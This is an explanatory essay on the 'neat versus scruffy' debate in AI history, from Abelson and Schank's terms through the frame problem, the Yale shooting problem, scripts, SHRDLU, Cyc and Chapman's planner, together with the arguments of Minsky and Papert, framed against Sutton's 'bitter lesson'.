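# Neats versus scruffies in AI, and whether the bitter lesson counts against elegant theories

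## What did "neat" and "scruffy" mean, and who used the words?

"Neat" and "scruffy" are nicknames for two kinds of artificial intelligence (AI) researcher and for the systems they build. A neat wants intelligence to rest on a small set of formal principles, such as logic or probability theory. A scruffy combines many ad hoc mechanisms and judges the result by whether it works. The words belong to the AI of the 1970s and 1980s, but the disagreement outlasted them. It intensified again after the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued in a short 2019 essay, "The Bitter Lesson", that in the long run, general methods using ever more computation beat systems built on human insight. Whether this counts against elegant theories, as many readers concluded, depends on what "elegant" means, and the old nicknames do little to clarify that.

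The words reached a wide audience in 1981, when the Yale social psychologist Robert Abelson gave a keynote address to the Cognitive Science Society. Abelson (1981), in *Constraint, Construal, and Cognitive Science*, described a new discipline whose members already disagreed about what it should be. Some cared most about studying thought as it really is. Because the world is messy and people have many purposes, realistic models of the mind grow long-winded and hard to handle. Others cared most about being scientific, so they modelled an idealised piece of the mind with a clean formalism and accepted that the result would be less realistic. Each camp denied that the other was doing cognitive science, since the first group's work seemed unscientific and the second's seemed to leave out cognition.

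Abelson saw the same split in art, politics, religion and child rearing. He took the names from "an unnamed but easily guessable colleague", who held that the major clashes in human affairs are between neats and scruffies. The words originally described temperaments rather than any particular technology. Neats like order and want no surprises, while scruffies prefer life's "rough-and-tumble".

Abelson favored the scruffy side and called his own group at Yale quintessentially scruffy. He thought it better to start with realistic, disorderly theories and tidy them up than to start with a formalism and loosen it, partly because he distrusted the belief that whatever is elegant must be true. It annoyed him that the neats had taken over the idea of "constraint", because Yale's programs relied on scripts (stored outlines of familiar events, such as a visit to a restaurant), which were full of constraints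 that nobody had bothered to write out.

### Who coined the words

The colleague was Roger Schank, according to *EP 4.4* (Wardrip-Fruin, 2008), part of a book that its author posted online. Schank, a computer scientist, had moved from Stanford to Yale in 1974 to work with Abelson on models of human memory. In a note introducing Schank's *Information Is Surprises* (1996), Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, credits him with "conceptual dependency", a scheme for representing the meaning of sentences, and with several ways of storing knowledge in networks, scripts and story-like forms.

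The date is harder to fix. Engelson, Hirst and colleagues (1996) tried to settle it from memory in *who first used "scruffy" and "neat"?*, a thread on the newsgroup comp.ai. One poster's best guess was a planning paper from 1987. Another pointed to a paper from 1986 but suspected people were already saying the words in the 1970s. Drew McDermott, who taught at Yale, had always seen Abelson credited and put the date at about 1980. Minsky remembered Abelson's paper but not its year. Dan Fass then quoted the paper and read it as crediting Schank. The British philosopher and AI researcher Aaron Sloman recalled hearing Abelson's talk in Berkeley and also thought Abelson had named Schank as the source.

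Wendy Lehnert is a better witness than most of them, since she joined Schank's group as a graduate student in the year he arrived. In *Cognition, Computers, and Car Bombs*, she recalls a 1975 workshop at MIT where the Yale students already felt left of centre in their methods but had no word for it yet. She credits Schank and Abelson jointly with the terms and says that they spread through AI soon after the 1981 address. Her account, written almost twenty years later, conflicts with histories that date the terms to the early 1970s. Most likely, Schank used them first in conversation at Yale between 1975 and 1981, which would mean that both names came from the scruffy camp.

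Researchers went on to use the words about each other. Poirier (2025), in *Neat Versus Scruffy*, a history of the labels, argues that researchers used them to define what an approach was committed to, to claim legitimacy for some designs over others, and eventually to draw the boundaries of symbolic AI, which works by manipulating explicit symbols such as words and logical formulas. In two commentaries in the same 1987 journal issue, Patrick Hayes and Ronald Brachman disagreed about whether the dispute was over. Hayes, a prominent champion of logic, described a "bitter civil war" between neat logicists and scruffy proceduralists and declared it over. Brachman thought it was still going on. Although he had spent a decade making knowledge systems more precise, he complained that conferences had begun to reject papers for not being formal enough.

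### Why the sorting does not hold still

The split was roughly geographic, with neats at Stanford and scruffies at MIT. The typical neat was John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence" and worked at Stanford. According to a summary by the psychologist Howard Gardner, which Wardrip-Fruin quotes, McCarthy believed that the acts that make up intelligence reduce to axioms that can be stated exactly in mathematical terms. In the newsgroup thread, Sloman remembered Stanford in the 1970s as a place of logic, theorem provers and general-purpose planners. At MIT, under Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert, people held that clean general methods could not work and that each domain needed a great deal of its own knowledge and know-how. Edinburgh is usually grouped with Stanford, and Yale with MIT.

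Sloman himself noted the exceptions. Schank, the arch-scruffy, came from Stanford, and David Marr, who tried to make the study of vision neat (without success, in Sloman's opinion), worked at MIT. Hayes, whom many regarded as the archetypal neat, recalled in 2016 that Schank had once called him a "neat with a scruffy heart", which Hayes took as a great compliment.

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon are the hardest to classify. At the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, the meeting that launched the field, only they had a working program, the Logic Theorist, which proved theorems in symbolic logic. Some historians group them with McCarthy, among the logic-minded researchers against whom Schank defined himself. But Pamela McCorduck, who interviewed Simon extensively, ties neatness to reasoning from premises and scruffiness to selective search through a maze, and supposes from Simon's work on human problem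 solving that he leaned scruffy.

The Logic Theorist looks neat because it worked on formal logic, but scruffy because it found its proofs by heuristics, rules of thumb that usually help but guarantee nothing. McCarthy wrote in 1958 that the formal system was only the program's subject matter, while the heuristics were in its code. He wanted a program whose heuristics were themselves statements in the formal language. Newell and Simon therefore look scruffy compared with McCarthy, but neat compared with Schank.

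Writers have also disagreed about Cyc, Douglas Lenat's project, begun in 1984, to write down common sense by hand. McCorduck called it determinedly scruffy. Other writers class it as neat, because Lenat's team wrote its facts in a language based on formal logic.

### Several quarrels under one pair of names

The confusion arises because the two words cover more than one disagreement. According to the entry *neats vs. scruffies* in the Jargon File, a long-running glossary of hacker slang, the conflict "tangles together two separate issues": whether AI should resemble human reasoning, and whether logic should come first. On the first issue, the entry describes neats as building systems that reason as people report themselves reasoning, and scruffies as professing not to care about the likeness so long as the program works. Abelson used the words in nearly the opposite way. His scruffies cared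 about realistic psychology, which his neats gave up for precision.

Newell (1983), in *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence*, lists about three dozen disputes with rough dates, some of them more than once because they ended and later resumed. "Neat versus scruffy" is not on the list, but the disputes that make it up appear as separate entries, each with its own dates. Newell warned that he had taken sides in some of these disputes. He also had a low opinion of such dichotomies in general, because people almost always define them vaguely and discussion seldom makes them clearer.

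Three of the ingredients matter most for what follows, and one is the dispute over logic and procedures. Suppose a program has to know that canaries are birds and that birds fly. A declarativist writes these down as statements and leaves a general reasoning engine to work out that canaries fly. A proceduralist writes routines for what to do when a canary comes up. Poirier (2018), in the conference talk *Pluralizing Logics*, describes neats and declarativists as aiming for soundness (the system derives only what follows) and completeness (it derives everything that follows), and scruffies and proceduralists as aiming to get the system working, even if it is somewhat messy. Newell dates this quarrel to the 1970s and says it resumed in 1980 with PROLOG, a programming language in which logical statements also serve as instructions. Hayes thought the opposition was false. He argued that logic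 is a set of ideas about what justifies an inference, not a style of programming, and that one can ask what justifies the inferences of any program, however it is written.

A different quarrel is over whether the theory or the program should come first. Lehnert describes it as a difference between problem-driven researchers, who start with a problem and look for a technology that can handle it, and technology-driven researchers, who start with a technology and look for a problem that suits it. Her example is a 1978 debate between Schank and the linguist Noam Chomsky, which she did not attend but heard about for years. Chomsky wanted a formal theory of what speakers know about syntax, separate from the untidy facts of how people talk. Schank wanted machines that could handle language, and thought the formalists were avoiding the hard part. By Lehnert's account, neither conceded anything.

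Another question is whether intelligence rests on one principle or many. The title of Minsky (1990), *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy*, runs three contrasts together. Patrick Winston, who edited the book in which the paper appeared, remarks in his introduction that an education in science or engineering leads people to expect a "simple, compact explanation" of everything, including intelligence. He noticed that some of those who wanted one had pinned their hopes on neural networks, which are webs of simple numerical units that learn by adjusting the strength of their connections. Such people want a single principle but have no use for logic, so it is unclear whether to call them neats or scruffies. Most of today's AI descends from their programme.

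### Knowledge, search, learning and compute

Sutton's essay draws its line in another place again, and four plain terms are enough to see where.

*Hand-built knowledge* means facts, rules or features of a domain that people write into a system when it might have learned them instead. A program can contain more of it than is obvious. In the 1960s and 1970s Abelson worked on an "ideology machine", which he presented as a general model of political belief. With one set of data it would argue like the conservative senator Barry Goldwater, and with another it should argue like someone else. Wardrip-Fruin examined its operations and found Goldwater's ideology in the procedures as well as the data, so new data alone could not have made it argue like a liberal. The program first looked for a reason to dismiss any statement from a source it rated negatively, even a statement that its own data supported.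 Other routines denied that bad actors ever did good and excused the lapses of good ones.

*Search* means finding a good answer by generating and testing many possibilities, such as sequences of moves in chess. There are usually far too many to try them all, so the skill lies in choosing which to try. *Artificial Intelligence, Language, and the Study of Knowledge*, an essay Papert co-wrote, describes a change of paradigm from the days when many people identified AI with this skill. The fundamental problem had become how to represent large amounts of knowledge. Newell includes "search versus knowledge" in his list of disputes and dates it from 1965 to 1980, which covers the years when Schank and Abelson worked on scripts.

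*Learning* means using data or experience to adjust a system's internal numbers so that its performance improves. In Newell's chronology, the choice between performance and learning helped to split early AI from the field of pattern recognition, and did not become an issue again until 1975. *Compute* is the amount of calculation used to build or run a system.

Neats and scruffies both relied heavily on hand-built knowledge. Schank's students typed in what happens in restaurants. McCarthy wanted to type in axioms about the world, and argued in 1958 that a program must be capable of being told something before it can learn it. The two camps disagreed about the form in which people should write the knowledge down, while Sutton objects to people writing it down at all.

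### Three things "elegant" can describe

"Elegant" also needs unpacking. Abelson partly did this in 1981, when he hoped that his colleagues could be realistic about the contents of thought and still "principled, even elegant" in describing its forms. It helps to go further and distinguish three senses.

A *simple method* is an elegant procedure for producing a system. For example, a computer can train an enormous neural network by repeating one short rule often enough, which is to nudge every internal number in the direction that reduces the error.

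A finished mind has *simple contents* if what it contains is elegant. A robot would have simple contents if it stored a few laws, such as "unsupported objects fall", and derived all its expectations about the physical world from them.

A *simple description* is an elegant theory of how a system behaves, whatever is inside it. For example, "It picks the move most likely to win" may predict a chess program's behavior very well, even when nobody understands how the program works inside.

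A system can be elegant in one of these senses but not the others. Sloman gave an example in the newsgroup thread, long before today's AI systems. He wrote that the revival of neural networks in the 1980s used a good deal of neat mathematics, but that on any non-trivial problem the networks' behaviour was scruffy and hard to understand.

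## How did neat and scruffy programs work, and where did each break down?

In 1958 McCarthy described a program, not yet built, that he called the advice taker. People would be able to add to its knowledge by giving it statements in formal logic, without rewriting the program. It would decide what to do by deducing consequences from those statements.

### From the desk to the airport

In McCarthy's example, someone sitting at a desk at home wants to get to the airport. The program starts with facts about where things are: at(I, desk), at(desk, home), at(car, home), at(home, county) and at(airport, county). It also has general rules, one of which lets it infer that the desk is in the county because the desk is at home and home is in the county. A person can walk between any two places in a walkable area, such as home, and a person at the car can drive between any two places in a drivable area,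 such as the county. A person who goes to a place is then at that place.

The desk and the car are both at home, so the traveller can walk from the desk to the car and will then be at the car. The car and the airport are both in the county, so the traveller can then drive to the airport. A rule for joining actions combines these two steps into a plan. Under a final rule, if a plan would bring about something the traveller wants, the traveller should do the plan's first step. The conclusion is do(go(desk, car, walking)).

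The design is neat because nothing in the reasoning engine is specific to cars or airports. Given statements about trains, the same engine could plan a rail journey.

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, in *Discussion of the Paper*, told McCarthy that the work belonged in a "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas". He objected that the example's conclusion did not really follow, since a taxi might be cheaper or the traveller might cancel the flight. The example also left out time, although the plan depends on when the plane leaves. Above all, a machine with human knowledge would hold countless millions of facts, and McCarthy had not explained how it would find the few that mattered. Bar-Hillel doubted that any program could separate the facts relevant to a given problem from all the others.

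McCarthy replied that he meant the example to help people think about the kinds of reasoning involved, not to be a practical travel planner. He accepted that real problems would need a more complex model, but thought that the conceptual difficulties already arose at this small scale and that solving them would make it easy to add complexity. Oliver Selfridge, a pioneer of pattern recognition, took what people would later call the scruffy position. He thought logical consistency didn't matter, only whether McCarthy could get the program to work as intended.

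### The frame problem

McCarthy was right that the difficulties arise at a small scale. The advice taker's facts aren't tied to a time, yet at(I, desk) stops being true as soon as the traveller walks to the car. *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy and Hayes, 1969) introduced a notation for change, the situation calculus. A situation is a snapshot of the world. A fluent is a fact that can be true in one situation and false in another. An action leads from one situation to the next, so result(wake up, S0) is the situation after someone wakes up in S0.

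The trouble starts with the second action. In an example from *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem* (Hanks and McDermott, 1986), John wakes up and then eats breakfast. One axiom guarantees that people are awake just after waking up, but none guarantees that John is still awake after breakfast. Deduction yields only what must be true, and the axioms don't rule out that breakfast put him back to sleep.

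So somebody has to add a statement that people are still awake after eating breakfast. McCarthy and Hayes ran into this while formalising a telephone call. The blog post *the history of the frame problem* (2017) quotes the passage in which they had to add that a person who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number. Such statements are called "frame axioms", and the need for so many of them is the frame problem.

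Most actions leave most facts unchanged, so the number of frame axioms is close to the number of actions times the number of changeable facts. With 10 actions and 20 facts, there are 200 pairs. If each action changes two facts, 20 statements describe what changes and 180 frame axioms describe what stays the same. With 100 actions and 1,000 facts, there are 200 statements about changes and 99,800 frame axioms.

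People seem to manage with one rule, that things stay as they are unless something changes them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* explains that classical logic cannot express this rule because it is monotonic, meaning that adding premises never removes a conclusion. The rule has an open-ended list of exceptions, so a conclusion drawn from it must be withdrawn when a new exception turns up. For example, we would normally conclude that moving a chair leaves its colour unchanged, but we would have to withdraw that conclusion on learning that the chair was moved into a vat of paint.

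Around 1980, logicians in AI therefore developed logics in which new information can cancel old conclusions. Raymond Reiter developed one, Drew McDermott and Jon Doyle another, and McCarthy a third, which he called circumscription. McCarthy replaced the 180 sentences with one, which states that a fact survives an action unless it is "abnormal" with respect to that action. Circumscription then keeps abnormality to the minimum that the axioms allow. McCarthy proposed this as the solution to the frame problem.

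### The Yale shooting problem

Hanks and McDermott checked whether it was. Their example has a gun and a man who is alive at the start. Loading the gun makes it loaded. Shooting the man with a loaded gun kills him, which is abnormal with respect to his staying alive. Everything else persists by default. Somebody loads the gun, waits for a while and then shoots. Two histories fit the axioms with as little abnormality as possible:

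| After | Intended history | Unintended history |
|---|---|---|
| the start | man alive | man alive |
| loading | man alive, gun loaded | man alive, gun loaded |
| waiting | man alive, gun loaded | man alive, gun unloaded (abnormal) |
| shooting | man dead (abnormal) | man alive |

In the unintended history, the gun mysteriously becomes unloaded during the wait. Every history contains at least one abnormality, because if nothing abnormal happens before the shot, the shot kills the man, which is itself an abnormality. Both histories in the table contain exactly one, so circumscription doesn't favor either and supports only conclusions that hold in both. It therefore can't establish whether the man survives.

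The same thing happens in Reiter's logic and in McDermott's own. People reason forwards in time, assuming at each moment that nothing odd happens, so they take the gun to be loaded when the shot is fired. The logics have no preferred direction, so they equally allow starting at the end, assuming that the shot had no unusual effect, and inferring that the gun must have been unloaded.

Other researchers quickly found repairs. Yoav Shoham built a logic that prefers histories in which abnormalities come as late as possible. Vladimir Lifschitz extended circumscription to let the axiom writer specify which abnormalities to rule out first. Hanks and McDermott thought these repairs abandoned the original hope of finding one simple addition to logic that would work for any problem, because a person now had to work out the right preference for each problem and justify it separately. The logical axiom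 then only restated that preference. Even "as late as possible" is not always right. If years pass before the shot, it is reasonable to doubt that the gun is still loaded.

In *A critique of pure reason*, McDermott (1987) criticized Hayes's 1978 "Naive Physics Manifesto", which had called for an all-out effort to express common sense in first-order logic (the standard logic of "all" and "some"). Hayes had hoped to study that knowledge without the distraction of writing programs. This makes sense if much of thinking is deduction, but McDermott no longer believed it was. When people plan, explain or guess, their conclusions usually go beyond what their premises guarantee. The shooting problem suggested that adding defaults to deduction would not be enough to account for such conclusions. If so, nobody can work out what people know without also working out how they use it, which means going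 back to writing programs.

McDermott's role in the argument mattered because he had helped invent one of the logics that failed. Israel (1987), in *On McDermott's First Critique*, compared such converts from logic to disillusioned Communists, though he granted that McDermott was too reasonable to become more antilogical than "the most illogical scruffie". Doyle (1987), who had invented that logic with McDermott, largely agreed with him. *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology* praised McDermott's attack on the idea that most reasoning is deductive.

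McCarthy still supported the logic approach. In his *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (1986), he conceded that Hayes's manifesto was on the wrong track, but his complaint was about Hayes's choice of basic concepts. In another file from the same month, *Difficulties with logic approach to AI* (1986), he called some of McDermott's difficulties real and others imaginary, and added a few of his own. He remained optimistic but acknowledged that the work might take a long time.

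On the narrow question, McCarthy has turned out to be right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts the technical frame problem as more or less solved, and several of the solutions are good enough for people who build logic-based systems. Bar-Hillel's question about relevance has proved much harder. The encyclopedia's example is a robot that takes a teacup out of a cupboard. It has to update its record of where the cup is and, if there was a spoon in the cup, where the spoon is. It could check every fact it holds, but a robot with anything like human knowledge would have to do this every time it moved. Most working programs change only the facts that the action obviously affects, which McDermott called letting sleeping dogs lie, so they can miss the spoon.

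A list of relevant facts for each action would not be enough, because relevance depends on the task. Being able to fill the cup now matters if the robot is making tea, while the empty space on the shelf matters if it is cleaning the cupboard. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that rules for recognising the context would themselves apply only in some wider context, and so on without end. The neat programs got stuck here mainly because they had no good way to apply the right knowledge at the right time, and better logic alone would not give them one.

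### Scripts

Schank and Abelson's scripts were, among other things, an answer to this question of relevance. When a story mentions a restaurant, the program retrieves a script of what usually happens in restaurants and ignores everything else.

Nearly everyone who reads "John went into a restaurant. He ordered a hamburger. He paid and left" will agree that John ate the hamburger, although that event is missing from the story. The restaurant script includes it. The script has roles (customer, waiter, cook, cashier), props (menu, food, check, money) and a sequence of scenes, from coming in and ordering to eating, paying and leaving.

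SAM (Script Applier Mechanism) was a Yale program by Richard Cullingford that used such scripts. It first turned each English sentence into Schank's conceptual dependency notation. It then matched the opening sentence to the start of the restaurant script, with John as the customer and the hamburger as the food. When a later sentence matched a later event in the script, SAM treated the ordinary events in between as having happened too. So it could answer that John had eaten the hamburger, or retell the story with a waiter in it.

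As Abelson pointed out, a script has more structure than a list of things that tend to happen together. Each event has to make the next one possible. Events recur because people and institutions have standard goals. Within a scene, the transactions, people, places and objects have to fit together. For example, people don't step off an airplane straight into a swimming pool.

Abelson admitted that much of this structure was not in the program. A prankster could have written a script in which the customer eats the check and gives the food to the cashier, and nothing in SAM would have ruled it out. The script would have been useless because no real story would match it, but Abelson considered this "a very weak way to recognize absurdity". He added that a later program, POLITICS, was less vulnerable.

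The check-eating customer points to a serious weakness in SAM, which stored the order of events in a restaurant but not the reasons for it. To understand why a customer storms out over a burnt hamburger, a program needs some account of what customers want and what they think they owe. Schank and Abelson had theories of goals and plans for such cases, but people had to write those by hand too, along with scripts for doctors' visits, laundromats and every other situation.

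The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, quoted by Wardrip-Fruin, complained that Schank had not shown his scheme to be more than "a collection of heuristics" that worked on certain examples. The complaint was fair, but the Yale group's messy approach produced programs that rephrased newspaper reports and made up stories, tasks that were hard even to state as theorem proving.

### SHRDLU and the blocks world

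Terry Winograd wrote SHRDLU, the most impressive language program of the period, at MIT between 1968 and 1970. It controlled a simulated robot arm over a table of coloured blocks and pyramids. If a person typed an order to pick up a block taller than the one the arm was holding, SHRDLU would identify the block, put down the one it was holding, clear anything off the new one and lift it. It could also answer questions about why it had taken each action. Winograd wrote the meanings of words as small procedures, which puts the program on the scruffy side of the dispute over logic and procedures.

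SHRDLU did so well because its world was tiny and it had a complete description of it. The order "put the pyramid on the block in the box" is ambiguous, because either the pyramid is already on the block or the block is already in the box. SHRDLU could check its description of the world to see which reading fitted. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the set of facts that might be relevant in such a microworld is fixed and known in advance. Bar-Hillel's problem does not arise, because the program can treat all of them as relevant.

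Outside the blocks world, both advantages disappear. An ordinary conversation can draw on almost anything the speakers know, and no program can consult a complete list of what is there. SHRDLU was also hard to extend because its grammar, word meanings and planning constantly called on one another, so a new word or kind of object could require changes in several places. A few more blocks were easy to add, but money, promises or a second person would each have required a new theory. Winograd gave up the approach and became one of its best-known critics.

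### Cyc

Lenat, an AI researcher at Stanford, drew the opposite lesson from programs like these. He thought they were brittle because they contained too little knowledge, and that the solution was to write down what was missing. He began Cyc in 1984 at MCC, an industry research consortium in Texas, and ten years later moved it to his own company, Cycorp.

Typical statements in CycL, the project's formal language, were that a mother is older than her child and that nobody can be in two places at once. Keeping millions of such statements consistent with one another is hopeless, so Lenat's staff divided them into "microtheories" that only have to be internally consistent. For example, Dracula can be a vampire in the microtheory for fiction even though vampires do not exist in the one for ordinary life. A general theorem prover was far too slow for a collection of this size, so the engineers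 added special-purpose reasoning modules, eventually more than a thousand, that each handled one type of problem quickly. This combination of a neat language and the very scruffy machinery that makes it usable helps explain why writers disagree about whether Cyc was neat or scruffy.

In 1986 Lenat estimated that building Cyc would take about 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. In a 2025 obituary for the project, the writer Yuxi Liu put the totals at roughly 30 million assertions, 2,000 person-years and $200 million. Not every assertion is a rule, so the two counts are not directly comparable, but the labour was almost six times the estimate. Cyc was supposed to eventually know enough to learn the rest by reading, but it never reached that point.

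Cyc found paying uses, such as helping researchers at the Cleveland Clinic search patient records. Its common sense is harder to judge because Cycorp kept most of its work private. In a 2015 review of the field, Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus noted that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of it. Lenat still believed in Cyc, and in a paper with Marcus in 2023, the year he died, he proposed pairing it with language models, so that Cyc could supply reasoning that people can inspect and the models could supply fluency. Liu concluded that Cyc had failed to mature and had left no public evidence of general intelligence. The secrecy leaves some room for doubt, but after forty years a system with broad common sense should have been easy to demonstrate. Language models have meanwhile learned much of the same everyday knowledge from text, without anyone writing it out as rules.

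### Chapman's planner

Planning programs did better, at least for a while, because someone later worked out what they were doing. *Planning for Conjunctive Goals* (Chapman, 1985), an MIT report that became a well-known journal article in 1987, opens with David Chapman's attempt to copy NOAH, which he had heard was the best planner available, for use as one part of a larger system. After four readings of the description and three misconceived attempts, he had a planner that worked "but no idea why".

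Planning is hard because goals interfere with each other. In the standard example, the "Sussman anomaly", block C sits on block A, and block B is beside them on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The arm can move one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of it. If it starts by putting B on C, A is stuck at the bottom of the pile. If it starts by moving C aside and putting A on B, B is stuck under A. The arm has to interleave the work on the two goals by putting C on the table, then B on C, then A on B.

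Gerald Sussman's program HACKER (1973) could solve this only with what Sussman called a hack. Other researchers spent the next few years looking for a cleaner solution. NOAH made the biggest advance in 1975 by leaving the order of the steps open until there was a reason to set it. Each new planner had its own data structures and terminology.

Chapman reduced all of this to the question of when a planner can be sure that a fact will be true at a certain point in a plan, if the order of the steps is not yet settled. He answered that something earlier must make the fact true, and that if any other step might come in between and undo it, a further step must restore it in time. He called the step that undoes the fact a "clobberer" and the one that restores it a "white knight". A computer can check these conditions quickly, even though the number of possible orderings grows exponentially with the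 length of the plan.

The same condition can also be used to build a plan. Whenever a fact that the plan needs is not secure, the condition gives every possible way to secure it, such as adding a step or moving a clobberer out of the way. Chapman's program, TWEAK, does only this, with a search to recover from wrong choices. On the Sussman anomaly, it starts with two unordered steps, putting A on B and putting B on C. Putting A on B would cover B, which has to be clear before it can move, so TWEAK schedules that step after the other. A has to be clear as well, so TWEAK adds a step that moves C to the table. Putting B on C would cover C too soon, so the new step goes first, which gives the right plan.

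Chapman proved that any plan his planner TWEAK returns will work, and that if it reports failure or runs forever, no plan exists. When he translated the earlier planners into his vocabulary, he found that all of them since HACKER had worked the same way, which even the people who wrote them had mostly failed to notice. This is about as good as neat theory gets, because a decade of hard-to-read programs turned out to have a simple description that Chapman could use to build a simpler program with a guarantee.

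TWEAK's guarantee holds only if every action comes with a complete list of what it changes, and those changes are the same in all circumstances. TWEAK assumes that anything not on the list stays as it was. This avoids the frame problem but rules out most real situations, and Chapman himself called the planner "almost useless" for the real world. For example, TWEAK cannot infer that when someone carries a block into another room, whatever is on top of it moves too. It also cannot handle a block with room for only two others on top. If a plan puts three blocks there, no single step prevents another, but any two steps together leave no room for the third. HACKER, an older and scruffier program, worked in a world with blocks of different sizes, which TWEAK could not represent.

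Chapman then proved that without this restriction, when an action's effects can depend on the circumstances or have further consequences, deciding whether a fact must hold at some point in a partly ordered plan is NP-hard. In the worst cases, the work required by every known method grows explosively as plans get longer. He saw the search for a quick test of what is still true as another form of the frame problem. He also proved that no procedure can always determine whether a plan exists, even in TWEAK's restricted language.

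Kambhampati and Nau, in *On the nature and role of modal truth criteria in planning*, found an error in Chapman's treatment of facts that are only possibly true, but TWEAK relies on the other half of his theory, which survived. Chapman's proof that planning is undecidable assumed an infinitely complicated starting situation, and he left open whether planning is still undecidable from a finite one. Erol and his co-authors (1995) found that it is if actions can delete facts or require facts to be false, but that it becomes decidable if actions can do neither.

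Worst-case theorems do not show how often hard cases come up, and Chapman saw three ways to carry on. Researchers could hope that the problems people care about are easy, which he doubted but regarded as an empirical question. They could accept planners whose plans sometimes fail. Or they could give up on a single method for everything, which he preferred. He had noticed that many domains share patterns, such as a resource that runs down, like fuel, money or space on top of a block. A planner can test whether enough of a resource is left by taking the amount at some earlier time, subtracting everything that might have been used since, and adding everything that has certainly been produced. At least that much remains. Chapman guessed that a few dozen such patterns, each with its own test, might cover most interesting domains. He acknowledged that this came "at the expense of some scruffiness",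 but it fitted his view that scruffy work should open up a subject, researchers should then use neat methods to find out what the programs were doing, and the limits of those methods should show where the next scruffy work should start.

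## Why did some expect intelligence to be messy and others expect it to be tidy?

The two camps expected different things partly because they worked on different problems. According to the blog Grand Text Auto (2008), the neat approach suited problems that were easy to put in mathematical terms, while scruffy AI grew out of fields such as linguistics and psychology and was meant for other kinds of problems. Both camps also gave arguments for their views, mostly before anyone had trained a large neural network, so we can now check how well those arguments have held up.

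### Formalisms that worked in one place

Abelson was criticising formal semantics, which analyses the meaning of sentences with logic, when he spoke in 1981 of the "touching self-delusion" that whatever is elegant must be true and general. He expected formal semantics to disappoint because other elegant formalisms had.

In the 1950s, anthropologists found they could define the words for relatives in different societies by combining a few features, such as sex and generation. A mother, for example, is female and one generation up. Many hoped to analyse language and culture in general this way. But apart from kinship terms and pronouns, hardly anything in any language turned out to be so orderly.

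Abelson's second case was rational decision theory, which many economists and some psychologists used to predict people's choices. The theory gives each possible outcome of an option a probability and a utility, a number for how much the person values that outcome. An option's total is the sum of each outcome's probability times its utility, and people should choose the option with the highest total.

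People's choices often violate expected utility theory. In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose approach Abelson preferred, reported that 80% of the people they asked would take 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain over an 80% chance of 4,000. Under the theory, this means that 3,000 pounds is worth more than 0.8 times as much to them as 4,000. But 65% preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000, which means that 3,000 is worth less than 0.8 times as much (0.2 divided by 0.25), so no utilities fit both choices. Some defenders of the theory responded by training people to follow it, but Abelson thought the defenders learned nothing about human psychology by doing so.

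His third case was a family of learning models that Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller published in 1955. These models treat learning as a change in the probability of a response. If each reward closes a fifth of the gap to certainty, a probability of 0.5 rises to 0.6 after one reward and 0.68 after two. Abelson found the models mathematically rich but applicable to very few problems.

He compared formal semantics to studying baseball through the physics of a bat hitting a ball. A physicist could learn a lot about trajectories but would never find out what a double play is, because people invented the rules of the game.

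Abelson's cases show that success in one domain is weak evidence about the next, but he picked only failures, so they can't show how often elegant theories fail outside their first domain. All three were theories of how people think, talk or behave, and a formalism that describes people badly can still be a good method. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, depends on updates much like Bush and Mosteller's, which move an estimate part of the way towards each new result. Decision theory failed as psychology but can still serve as a standard for how an agent should choose.

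### Biology instead of physics

In his 1990 essay, Minsky gave a reason to expect such failures. He thought that logicians and neural network researchers were both wrong to want to explain intelligence as physicists explain matter, with as few assumptions as possible. He recommended biology as the model instead, because the brain's abilities come from thousands of specialised subsystems that evolved over hundreds of millions of years. In Winston's summary, AI has no counterpart to Maxwell's equations, the few laws that unify electricity and magnetism.

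Minsky also argued that a mind needs this variety. Hearing "Mary gave Jack the book" produces a picture of the scene, a sense of the movements involved, a script for giving, and guesses about why Mary did it. If one gets stuck, another can take over, whereas a system with a single scheme has nothing to fall back on. Similarity also depends on the purpose. Two armchairs of the same shape are equally good for sitting in, but if one is much heavier, they are very different for someone carrying them upstairs.

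He thought logic was too rigid for this. Outside mathematics, "all birds fly" means something like "in this context, it usually helps to assume that a bird can fly". Programs made of if-then rules had a related problem. Whenever a program failed, the programmer added a rule, which worked well until there were so many rules that they began to interfere with one another.

Minsky was just as critical of neural networks. He said that uniform networks lacked the short-term memory to parse a sentence, or to explore one alternative and then return to try another. Nobody could read the knowledge in their numbers, and he thought this would eventually stop them learning harder things. He expected future designers to work more like sculptors, choosing dozens of different learning modules and deciding how to connect them.

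He did consider training "one single, huge net" to do everything. He admitted that this was possible in principle, since evolution was itself "one great learning-search" and had produced the human brain. But evolution had needed a billion years and an astronomical number of lives, so he did not think training such a net was a realistic plan.

This part of the essay has aged badly. Today's language models mostly repeat one kind of layer dozens of times, and a single network can parse sentences, write programs and plan. Minsky was right that such systems would be hard to understand and that they need a working memory, which language models have because they can look back at the preceding text. He may well have been right that a capable mind contains many different mechanisms, since training can produce specialised parts inside a network that started out uniform. But he was wrong to think that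 people would have to design those parts.

His argument from biology also has a weakness. Evolution made the whole body as messy as the brain, yet biologists found that all living things share DNA. So a messy product of evolution can still have a simple principle behind it.

### The tiger's stripes

Two years before Minsky's essay, his longtime collaborator Papert explained in *One AI or Many?* (1988) why a shared principle might not help much. He imagined one biologist asking how tigers came to have stripes and another asking how life began in the primeval soup. The second may find a mechanism behind all life, but it will not explain the stripes. Papert thought AI researchers kept making the mistake of expecting a universal mechanism to explain such particulars. Newell believed that one kind of program, built from if-then rules, could capture all knowledge. The psychologists David Rumelhart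 and James McClelland, leaders of the neural network revival, had similar hopes for networks. Papert expected neither side to win, because both were looking for one mechanism and he thought the interesting question was how kinds of thinking differ.

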